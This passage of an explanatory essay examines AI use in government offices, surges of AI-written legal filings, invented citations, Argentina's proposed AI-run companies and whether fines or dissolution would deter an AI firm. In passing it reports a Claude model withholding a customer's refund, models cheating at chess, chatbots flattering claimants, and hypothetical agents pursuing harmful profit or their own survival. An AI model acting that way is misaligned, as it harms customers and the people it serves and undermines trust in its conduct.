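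This puts the human where a mistake would hurt the patient most. The payment scheme is less reassuring, because the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10%, refusing a $20,000 implant would earn a company $2,000. The government adjusts the payments for the quality of the reviews, which should help, but counting the money saved is much easier than determining whether a patient needed the implant.

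Britain has better measurements, though of a simpler tool. In late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months to draft, summarise and search. In results the government published in June 2025, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to nearly two working weeks a year. The figure relies on their own estimates.

The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial in the same months and also watched people do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. Today's models would surely do better with spreadsheets, but whether the time saved makes an office more productive depends on how people use it.

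Another British tool, Consult, sorts the public's answers to government consultations by theme. The government said in October 2025 that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Officials still decide water policy, but few of them will read the 50,000 responses, so a concern that the software files under the wrong theme may not reach anyone.

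Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, is developing a similar aid for assessing enterprise agreements, which set pay and conditions for an employer's workforce. Before approving an agreement, the Commission checks, among other things, that workers will be better off overall. According to its *General Manager statement* (2026), an AI assistant will extract dates, compare clauses and flag possible problems. Specialist staff will then review the flags and write a report, and a Commission Member will decide whether to approve the agreement.

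APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* shows that in October 2026 the tribunal changed its public statement on AI from "we are exploring the use of AI" to "we use AI". The tribunal now also discloses that it uses agents to automate administrative tasks, but it still rules out generative AI for decisions under the Fair Work Acts. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* records that the ombudsman, a separate agency that enforces workplace law, calls its own AI "strictly advisory".

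A person therefore keeps the final decision in each of these systems, at least formally. This counts against a strong form of the delegation claim, though less than it may seem to. If the Australian assistant misses a clause that cuts overtime pay, the staff may not look for it, and the Member may approve an agreement that should have failed. The software would then have settled a decision that the tribunal had not delegated to it. How often this happens depends on whether the people who sign actually check the software's work, and official descriptions of the systems can't establish that.

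### A tribunal and its new applicants

Applications to the same tribunal rose from 40,190 in the 2023–24 financial year to about 44,000 in the next. QLS Proctor (2026) reported that the tribunal's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, expected 53,000 to 54,000 in 2025–26. When the Commission looked for an explanation, it found that the rise coincided with the release of ChatGPT.

Hatcher tried the method himself by telling ChatGPT that he had been dismissed and giving it a few basic facts. In under ten minutes he had an application ready to file and a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story", according to Dynamic Business. ChatGPT also suggested he could expect $15,000 to $40,000. An invented story is a worse problem than an invented court case because a tribunal can look up a case but may need a hearing to find out what happened at work.

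Polished writing also removes a rough sign that a claim might be weak. Staff used to get that sign from confused, bad writing, though relying on it sometimes wronged applicants who had a good case but poor English. Hatcher says it has become harder to identify and dispose of hopeless cases quickly, which delays the good ones. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, the Commission has already begun to slip on performance measures such as the share of decisions it makes within 12 weeks.

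He attributes the growth mainly to AI. Research for the Commission partly supports this. About 40% of surveyed applicants had used generative AI, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). Chatbots directed some people who couldn't claim unfair dismissal towards a different kind of claim and flattered others into overrating their chances.

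But a 70% rise in three years means that about 41% of today's workload is additional (0.7 divided by 1.7). If 40% of applicants use AI, it can account for nearly all of the growth only if hardly any of them would have applied without it, which seems unlikely. However, Commission members thought they saw AI in 50% to 75% of cases, so the survey may have missed some users.

Other institutions report similar rises. Claims to British employment tribunals have grown so fast that the backlog reached 64,000 in March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports a rise in complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman, where a new law on renters' rights is also a likely cause. The German and American figures in the table come from *Characterizing Agentic Flooding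 of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) and *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026).

| Institution | What rose | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Work Commission, Australia | Total workload | Over 70% in three years |
| US federal courts | Lawsuits in which a party has no lawyer | 79% above the 2005–2022 average by 2025 |
| Some German social courts | Cases | 55% in one year |
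| British employment tribunals | Claims | 39% in one year |
| Property Ombudsman, Britain | Complaints | Over 50% in two years |

Schmitz and colleagues looked for such surges in 12 countries and found 84 that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. In 87% of them, people used a language model to write legally sophisticated text with little effort and did the rest by hand. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Agents that navigate government websites on their own did not yet play a visible part, although officials would have trouble noticing them because a form filled in by an agent can look like any other.

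The collection includes only surges that drew public comment about AI, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also can't separate the effect of AI from other causes, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

### American lawsuits without lawyers

The American federal courts offer the best evidence, because their records go back decades. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Between 2005 and 2022, people without lawyers were involved in an average of 23,210 new cases a year, or about 11% of the total. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, when the share reached 16.8%. The rise has continued in 2026, with 29,323 cases as of May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

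The details of the increase are consistent with AI having made court filings easier to write. Nearly all of it came from people who sued, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is telling a clear story, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases. All but six states exceeded their highest count from any year before 2023, so a local change in court rules can't explain the increase. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year, including some written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026.

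Even so, AI probably isn't the whole explanation. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that federal lawsuits filed by people without lawyers rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423 over a similar period, so more than a third of the later filings are additional. Yet a test for AI-like style flagged only 13.9% of complaints in the two categories where the increase was especially pronounced. That figure allows for false alarms and excludes complaints written on standard court forms. Many people may have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves, which no detector would pick up. Others may have sued for reasons unrelated to AI.

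The new cases make more work for courts. In its first 180 days, a case without a lawyer used to generate 16.9 entries in the court's record, such as motions, replies and orders, but by the second quarter of 2025 it generated 23.3. Because there were also more cases, the total for the average court rose 158%. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5, presumably because lawyers use AI too. Courts were still resolving cases about as quickly as before. They may have become more efficient, or they may be giving each document less attention, but the records don't show which.

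### What people gain from AI help

A surge in claims is not in itself a harm, because many people who have a right to a benefit, a refund or a hearing never ask for it. The rules are hard to understand and the forms take hours. Some governments plan their budgets around this. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's welfare department bases its budgets on how many entitled people have claimed in the past. If AI helps the rest to claim, the department will be short of money, but only because it will be paying people what they were already legally entitled to.

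American health insurance is a good example of how much a letter can achieve. In 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals by private Medicare plans, and the plans reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. People probably appeal the strongest cases first, so the success rate would fall if everyone appealed, but it would have to fall very far before AI-written appeals stopped being useful to patients.

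The results in court are less encouraging. People who sued without a lawyer lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that they still very rarely win, so it is unclear whether people are getting more justice or only more access to a courtroom.

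That may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out settlements. In Levy's own data, settlements among cases resolved within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, and their share of those cases rose from about 20% to 23%. A settlement may be small or unfair, but it usually gives the plaintiff something. If the easily produced complaints had been mostly worthless, the share of cases that settled would probably have fallen.

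Cohen-Sasson's results suggest the opposite. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. The AI-like complaints cited more law but were no more likely to succeed. Both findings can be true because Shah and Levy compare all such cases before and after 2022, while Cohen-Sasson compares recent complaints with each other. People with weak cases may be more likely to use AI. A style test will also mainly identify people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, who may be the least careful users.

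Bad advice is most dangerous when the person can't correct the mistake later. Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

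These are poor results for questions that have official answers. A judge or an opposing lawyer may catch a chatbot's mistake about case law, but a voter who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer loses the chance to vote. People in lawsuits often have nowhere else to turn for help, whereas anyone can get voting information free from an election office. An AI company could avoid much of the risk by sending voting questions there.

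### Invented cases, in filings and in rulings

The best-known harm from AI-written filings is fabricated court cases. The problem became famous in 2023, when a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of such incidents since April 2025. It contained 712 decisions at the end of that year, about 90% of them written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

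The number of cases per quarter now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. He credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of people who sue without a lawyer each year in American federal courts alone.

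The counts for recent quarters will probably grow as more cases come to light. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for earlier years, but the database held only 712 cases when 2025 ended, so more than 200 older cases seem to have come to light later. The database also includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. If models now invent fewer cases but still cite real ones that don't support their claims, judges will catch a smaller share of the errors, and the count will fall faster than the actual number of errors.

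*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the incidents involve people representing themselves, but professionals acting for the state make the same mistake. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. It apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of confirmed and suspected British incidents reached 100 that October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026).

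Fabrications also appeared in court rulings. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, such as made-up quotations. In letters published that October, the judges told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT for one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

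A trial judge in Georgia signed a divorce order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as busy American judges often ask the winning side to prepare one for them to sign. The state's Court of Appeals threw it out in June 2025.

None of these judges had decided to let AI rule on anything. Text from a language model had legal force for a while because it was in the usual format and someone with authority signed it. This is closer to Harari's picture of AI gaining power from within institutions than Albania's AI minister is, and it required no plan by the AI or anyone else. The example is fairly hopeful because opposing lawyers had the skill and motive to read the orders closely and got them reversed, though a person without a lawyer might not have noticed the problems.

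### Fees, caps and more AI

Institutions that receive too much text can make it harder to submit, or they can process it faster. Governments had put up some kind of barrier in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues studied. Japanese officials blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Such measures are quick and have worked in earlier surges. But they deter poor people and those who struggle with computers most, so a fee could easily take away the access that a free chatbot had provided.

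Since 20 October 2026, Australia's workplace tribunal has required people who use generative AI to prepare a document for it to say so and to confirm that they have checked the contents. They can't use another AI tool for the check. The rule may reduce the number of invented cases in these documents. It will probably have less effect on the number of applications, because most people have already decided to apply by the time they read it.

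The clearest measurements of rationing come from outside government. arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers before journals review them, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, and called the cap a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month.

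October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The cap may well have slowed the growth, but one month is too short a period to judge it. A limit per person only restricts people who submit a lot. If the growth comes mainly from many people who each submit one or two papers, the cap will hardly affect it. Co-authors can also get around the cap by taking turns as the submitter.

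Courts would face the same difficulty. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-like complaints were more likely than others to come from people appearing in the data for the first time, so a limit on lawsuits per person would miss most of them. Unlike journals, courts also can't turn away valid claims because they are busy, and in the United States only Congress can add federal judges.

On the receiving side, governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, for example to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. Nearly all of these tools handle a single step, and a tool that spots a forged certificate takes little authority away from anyone. But like the Australian government with Robodebt, these offices turned to software because they had too many files, not because it judged cases better. This matters for the delegation claim because an office with a growing backlog has reason to hand over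 the next step as well, whether or not anyone has shown that the software does it better. Shah and Levy already suggest that the United States may need a new lower court that would triage the simplest cases mostly with AI.

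## The dispute over companies run by AI: Argentina's proposal

In nearly all the offices described so far, a person still signs the decision, even when software has largely made it. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed companies in which AI agents would make decisions openly and in the company's own name. Harari replied four days later, turning his general warning about AI in institutions into an argument about a specific bill.

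### Legal persons and limited liability

A legal person is an entity, human or not, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies and cities are legal persons, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand has been one since 2017, with human guardians who act for it. The status mainly determines who owns and owes what, and it doesn't imply that the entity thinks. When a bakery company borrows money, for example, the company owes it, and the bank doesn't have to find out who holds the shares.

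Under another rule, limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they have invested. If four friends each put $25,000 into a restaurant company and it fails owing $300,000, the creditors can take whatever the company has left but not the friends' houses. This protection makes people willing to invest in businesses they don't manage, but the people the company owes bear the remaining loss. A bank can protect itself by asking the owners to guarantee its loan, while a pedestrian hit by the restaurant's delivery van has no way to do this.

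Limited liability doesn't protect managers from prosecution for their own crimes, which is why it matters so much whether a company has any human managers.

### What the bill contains

Milei made the proposal in a Financial Times article on 4 June, "Argentina invites AI to break free". He promised to let AI develop "without the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). The government had already sent Congress a bill on 29 May, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, describes a general overhaul that would give shareholders more freedom to write their own rules.

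The bill adds two kinds of company. One is the automated company, defined as one that needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation (quoted in Pessarini, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*). The other is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Its rules are in a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and its members hold digital tokens instead of shares.

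News reports disagreed about whether these companies would need any people. Part of the confusion probably comes from the definition of an automated company, because a company can have owners and directors but no employees, as many one-person businesses do. Milei's phrase, "non-human corporations", suggested something much more radical than a company without employees.

The May text was surprisingly traditional about DAOs, the more autonomous of the two, because Article 260 required human administrators named in the public register. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) also pointed to the promoter, the person who sets the company up, who would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. But the promoter's liability to outsiders for those obligations ends once the company is properly registered. From then on, the company pays from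 its own assets for any damage the program does, and the administrators pay only for their own misconduct, such as deliberate wrongdoing or breaking the law.

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, told senators on 24 June that there was no reason to think companies run by AI would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The committee had doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). In August the company-law specialist Ricardo Nissen told the committee that the bill would enshrine cheating (ANDigital, 2026, *Drástica advertencia por la nueva Ley General de Sociedades*).

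The government then backed down. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported on 19 August that AI companies would need a responsible person. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said she wanted much firmer responsibility for automated companies, with "responsables físicos", meaning human beings. But she also said that the managing body should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

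The difference could decide whether the change achieves anything, because a legal person can be another company. If an automated company can name as its responsible party a second company that has no assets and is run by the same software, an injured customer gains very little. The chain of responsibility has to end with a human, or with a company that has enough money to pay.

A separate bill in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, adds to the confusion. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title refers to human responsibility. A reader who mixes up the two bills could easily conclude that the government's had always required a responsible human.

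The government's bill was still in committee on 27 September, according to Pessarini, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. As of early December 2026, Argentina has a proposal for AI-run companies and a promised amendment that would make them less autonomous, but apparently no law.

### Harari's case against it

Harari published "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents" in the Financial Times on 8 June. He had warned at Davos in January that governments might one day make AIs legal persons, but had not expected this within months. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* reproduces much of the article in Spanish. Harari grants that AI companies could create enormous wealth, but objects that legal personhood confers many powers at once. A company that can own assets can also hire people, trade abroad, sue its critics and give money to political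 campaigns, and under Milei's plan AI agents could make all of these decisions.

Strictly speaking, the bill makes the company, not the AI, a legal person. Harari's argument still holds, because whoever controls a company can use its rights. For example, an AI that can direct a company's lawyers can sue through the company without having its own right to sue.

On punishment, Harari argues that a human chief executive fears bankruptcy as a corporate being, but fears ten years in prison even more as a biological being. An AI chief executive would be purely corporate. Bankruptcy would amount to ceasing to exist, so the AI would presumably do anything to avoid it. Harari also expects AI companies to be expert at finding loopholes, though experiments have so far given better evidence of how well models read tax rules than of how well they exploit the gaps.

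Milei had cited the Dutch East India Company as a pioneer of limited liability that helped make Amsterdam a centre of world trade. Harari replied that people felt the consequences most sharply in Jayakarta, in present-day Indonesia. The company captured the port in 1619, burned it, and built a new city called Batavia, from which it ruled an Asian empire for the benefit of its shareholders. Historians call the company a "company-state". Harari wrote that countries that make AIs legal persons risk an unprecedented "AI-state", in which non-human corporations would govern the people. Milei hoped to make Buenos Aires a new Amsterdam, but his proposal might put the city under corporate rule, as Batavia was.

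This shows that a company can become a government, but the Dutch East India Company had much more than legal personhood. Its charter of 1602 gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade in Asia and allowed it to build forts, keep soldiers and make treaties. Nobody has proposed letting an AI company in Argentina keep soldiers, and such a company would be more likely to gain power through its economic importance. If a few AI companies paid a large share of Argentina's taxes, ministers would be reluctant to close one. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar fear about states that depend on AI profits.

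The comparison also weakens Harari's point about prison. People ran the Dutch East India Company, but fear of prison restrains managers only when the state wants to punish what they do. In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who had taken Jayakarta, killed or enslaved most of the inhabitants of the Banda Islands to secure the nutmeg trade. No court with power over him was going to send him to prison for it, and his employers later gave him a second term as governor-general.

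The company also ended without a revolt. It ran up debts, the Dutch state took it over, and its charter lapsed at the end of 1799. The Dutch government then ruled the colony for most of the time until Indonesians won independence in the 1940s. This supports Milei's case, because a state could dissolve even a company that ruled an empire. But the dissolution came only after almost 200 years and did little for the people of Java.

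### Milei's reply

Milei replied at length on 18 June. He wrote that Harari's alarm surprised him because *Sapiens* calls limited liability one of "humanity's most ingenious inventions". The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* sets out his main arguments.

One is that governments already punish companies without imprisoning them, through fines, confiscation and dissolution. If an AI agent "values its own survival, continuity, or resources", he wrote, these penalties could deter it too. He also suggested that a sophisticated AI might be more cautious than a person, because it could calculate the consequences precisely. He cited Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, in which robots follow built-in rules against doing harm. This is an odd choice, because in most of the book's stories those rules produce unexpected behaviour.

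Milei replied that people look for loopholes too, and nobody proposes to abolish corporations for that reason. He is right, but he ignores the cost of finding them. If finding a tax loophole takes $200,000 worth of lawyers' time, only companies that can save more than that will look for it. If an agent can find it for $200, small companies will look as well, and a loophole that once cost the treasury little could become expensive.

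Milei's best argument is that autonomous AI businesses may appear whether or not the law recognises them. A registered company has a name, accounts and property that a court can seize, all of which an anonymous program trading in cryptocurrency may lack. The May text would also have let the authorities demand information about how a DAO's technology works, though they would have needed a court order for trade secrets.

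However, refusing to recognise AI companies doesn't leave them outside the law. Someone launched the agent, pays for its computing and collects its profits, and a court can hold that person liable without limit. The legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people would use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Someone with dishonest plans might well register an AI company voluntarily for that protection rather than for the supervision.

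Recognition would also leave courts to decide how to attribute will, liability and proof when no human operates the business, which Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) identifies as the most delicate problem. Fraud, for instance, generally requires an intention to deceive. If an agent tells 10,000 customers that their refunds are on the way and keeps the money, a prosecutor has to show that somebody meant to deceive them, but the human administrator may never have known about it.

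### Whether fines and dissolution would deter

Suppose a company has assets of $1 million and can run a scheme that brings in $3 million and costs other people $20 million. The authorities catch such schemes 20% of the time, and then take the gain and everything else the company owns. The company has an 80% chance of gaining $3 million and a 20% chance of losing $1 million, so its expected profit is $2.4 million minus $0.2 million, or $2.2 million.

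A larger fine doesn't help. Parliament could set it at $100 million, but the company would still have only $1 million to lose. Legal economists call such a company judgment-proof, a term that Steven Shavell of Harvard popularized in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. To make the scheme unprofitable, the company must have more at stake or the authorities must catch it more often.

| Chance that the authorities catch the scheme | Least the company must stand to lose, besides the gain |
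|---|---|
| 5% | $57 million |
| 20% | $12 million |
| 50% | $3 million |
| 75% | $1 million |

So precise calculation doesn't give an AI the caution Milei hopes for. An agent that maximises expected profit and calculates perfectly will run this scheme. It would refuse only if its makers had given it some aversion to risk or to breaking the law. The tests of agents give mixed evidence that makers achieve this. One Claude model withheld a customer's refund when told to maximise its balance, and in the Palisade study some models cheated at chess when they were losing.

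Milei's argument does work for a valuable company. If the company expects another $15 million in future profits, dissolution costs it $16 million in total. A 20% chance of dissolution is then an expected loss of $3.2 million, more than the $2.4 million the scheme offers. An established AI insurer with loyal customers would probably behave much like an established human one. But dissolution is a weak deterrent for a new company set up for a single scheme, and AI makes such companies cheap to create and run.

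Dissolving a company also doesn't delete its software. If the same model runs 50 companies and a court closes one, the other 49 continue. A human manager who loses a company loses a job and perhaps a reputation, but the model may have nothing comparable to lose. The threat of dissolution can therefore deter the agent only if it cares about the survival of that particular company, which goes beyond Milei's condition that the agent values its own survival.

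Harari and Milei both assume that an AI chief executive would fear bankruptcy, but draw opposite conclusions. They can both be right at different times. While a company is healthy, fear of bankruptcy encourages caution. Once it is nearly bankrupt, it has little left to lose, and a reckless gamble may be its only way to survive. Human managers also gamble in this situation, but they have to consider the risk of prison, which an AI does not face.

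### What a human manager adds

Suppose the company has a manager who would receive a tenth of the gain, or $300,000. She keeps it 80% of the time, so the scheme is worth $240,000 to her on average. If she goes to prison whenever the authorities catch the company, the scheme is no longer attractive if she considers prison at least as bad as losing $1.2 million. Most people would probably want much more than that to spend several years in a cell. The threat of prison deters her even if the company has no money to pay a fine.

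A human manager can also refuse, resign or go to the police. That raises the chance of detection above 20% if she understands what the software is doing. An administrator who signs whatever the agent produces raises it much less.

Harari probably overstates how much executives fear prison, though. Outside Iceland, very few senior bankers went to prison over the 2008 crisis. If the manager goes to prison in only one in ten of the cases that the authorities catch, her risk falls to 2%, and prison would have to feel as bad as losing $12 million to deter her. The gap between human and AI companies is therefore real, but smaller in practice than in law. It could grow if prosecutors became more willing to charge executives, or disappear if human directors became figureheads.

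### Insurance and capital as substitutes

A government could instead require every company run by AI to insure itself against the harm it causes. Lawrence Solum, an American legal scholar, discussed the idea in 1992 in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, which considers whether an AI could manage a trust. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots and the status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous ones. More than 150 experts objected to that status in an open letter, and the Commission didn't take it up.

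In the example, an insurer that understood the company's plan would expect a 20% chance of paying victims $20 million, or $4 million on average. It would charge at least that much, which is more than the scheme brings in, so the scheme would lose money. But if the insurer can't tell honest companies from dishonest ones, it has to charge them all the same premium. If one company in 100 runs the scheme, the fair premium is $40,000, and the dishonest company still expects to make $2.16 million.

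Insurance would at least pay the victims in the cases that come to light. It would also deter harm if insurers inspected the agents before covering them, for example by testing them in copies of the company's work. An insurer with $20 million at stake has good reason to do that. Insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate harm, so the law would have to require them to pay the victims first and then recover what they could from the company.

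The other substitute is a minimum amount of capital. At a 20% chance of detection, the company needs $12 million at stake, so the law could require it to keep that much where a court can reach it. This is simpler than insurance and doesn't depend on an insurer's judgement. But it would exclude the small start-ups that Argentina hopes to attract, and $12 million would be too little for a larger scheme.

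Neither measure helps with harms that have no price or that nobody can trace. An insurer can compensate a cheated customer, but it can't easily compensate a country for an election that AI companies have influenced with legal donations. Legislators could deal with that directly by barring companies without human control from donating to campaigns. The lawyer Fernando Tomeo objects in *Milei vs. Harari* (2026) that innovation shouldn't become an excuse to weaken proven principles. His objection would be somewhat weaker if the law limited what these companies could do in this way.

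### What existing law already allows

Some legal scholars think AI can already run a company without any new law. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a method in 2014 that uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American form with very flexible rules. A founder creates an LLC and writes an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions. The founder then leaves, and the company continues without members. The model statute that many states follow normally dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member, but Bayern argued that the founder could draft the agreement to avoid this. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, replied that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes that way. The method remains largely untested.

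Ordinary corporations are harder to run without people. Delaware, where most large American companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, and Britain requires at least one. But a human director can promise to do whatever the AI recommends, and no company register would show it. Since 2021, Wyoming has let a program manage a DAO that registers as an LLC, provided that someone can still update the program.

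Some US states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho barred AI, along with animals and inanimate objects, from legal personhood in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. These laws would stop a court from treating a chatbot as the owner of a house, but they probably wouldn't stop the chatbot from running a company that owns the house, since the company is already a legal person. An Ohio bill from 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors or managers.

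Even that might not be enough. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the American law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that companies can move their registration easily, that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and that jurisdictions compete for registration fees. American states generally recognise companies from other states, so a business that Ohio refused to register could register in Wyoming and still sell to people in Ohio. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. If that is right, the companies that most need a human director would be especially likely to register where the law doesn't require one.

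## Human review, appeal and other protections

Requiring a human director is one way to keep people in charge of an organisation that runs on AI. Harari has proposed several others, but he has little faith in built-in safety mechanisms, which engineers would probably try first. He told *Noema* that people who think "we can just build some safety mechanisms into it" misunderstand AI, because nobody can anticipate everything a system will do if it learns and changes by itself.

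### Harari's remedies

Harari's main remedy is to strengthen institutions that correct themselves. He argues that truth is harder to find than fiction is to produce, so a society that merely lets information flow will mostly get fiction. It therefore has to fund institutions that do the slow work of checking claims, such as universities, newspapers and courts. In *Nexus* he contrasts science, which rewards people for exposing its mistakes, with churches that claim to be infallible.

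This is sensible but incomplete. Australia had courts, a free press and an ombudsman throughout Robodebt, and the scheme still ran for years. An institution also needs a way to change its rules when someone finds an error.

Harari's second remedy is a ban on AI systems that pose as people. *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that in July 2023 he wanted prison terms for technology executives who allowed such impersonation. In a New York Times essay the following year (reproduced in Tony's blog post *Yuval Noah Harari asks*), he welcomed AI in classrooms and clinics as long as it identifies itself, but reserved freedom of speech for humans. The EU's AI Act has a milder rule that requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine.

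With such a rule, a claimant at a benefits office would know when to ask for a human, but the decision itself would be no better. The rule is also hard to apply to work done partly by a model and partly by a person. If a model writes a letter and an official signs it, the signature is real, but the official may have read only the first paragraph.

The third remedy is to deny AI legal personhood everywhere. The newsletter Future of Citizenship, which largely shares Harari's view, points out that global bans are hard to achieve.

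### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

Most governments have settled on a different protection, human review, which requires that a person check, approve or be able to reverse an automated decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials can depart from its advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

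Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They are poor at judging a system's advice, so they accept some that is bad and reject some that is good. Police in London, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine. Green also argues that review can make matters worse, because an agency can buy a flawed system, assign a clerk to review its output and blame the clerk for what goes wrong.

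Some of the best field evidence comes from American judges, who decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to go free before trial. Dozens of jurisdictions give them a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores calculated from the person's age and criminal record. The formula is much simpler than a language model, but judges' responses to it show how experienced officials treat advice they are free to ignore.

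In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge was shown a formula's bail recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The judge's ruling matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and 69.9% when the judge hadn't. The formula's recommendations were harsher than the judge's rulings. Even after seeing a recommendation of cash bail, the judge released the person without it 48% of the time.

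It is hard to tell whether those rulings were right, because nobody can observe what a person would have done if the judge had released them without bail. Random assignment partly solves this problem by making the two groups of defendants alike, so each should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on release. If the judge releases more of these people without bail after seeing the scores, fewer of them are getting unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores changed some rulings but made no significant difference to their accuracy.

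Following the formula every time would have led to more unnecessary bail, and so would following Llama 3, an open language model. The Llama 3 result is weak evidence about today's models, since Llama 3 is old and received only a short list of facts about each person.

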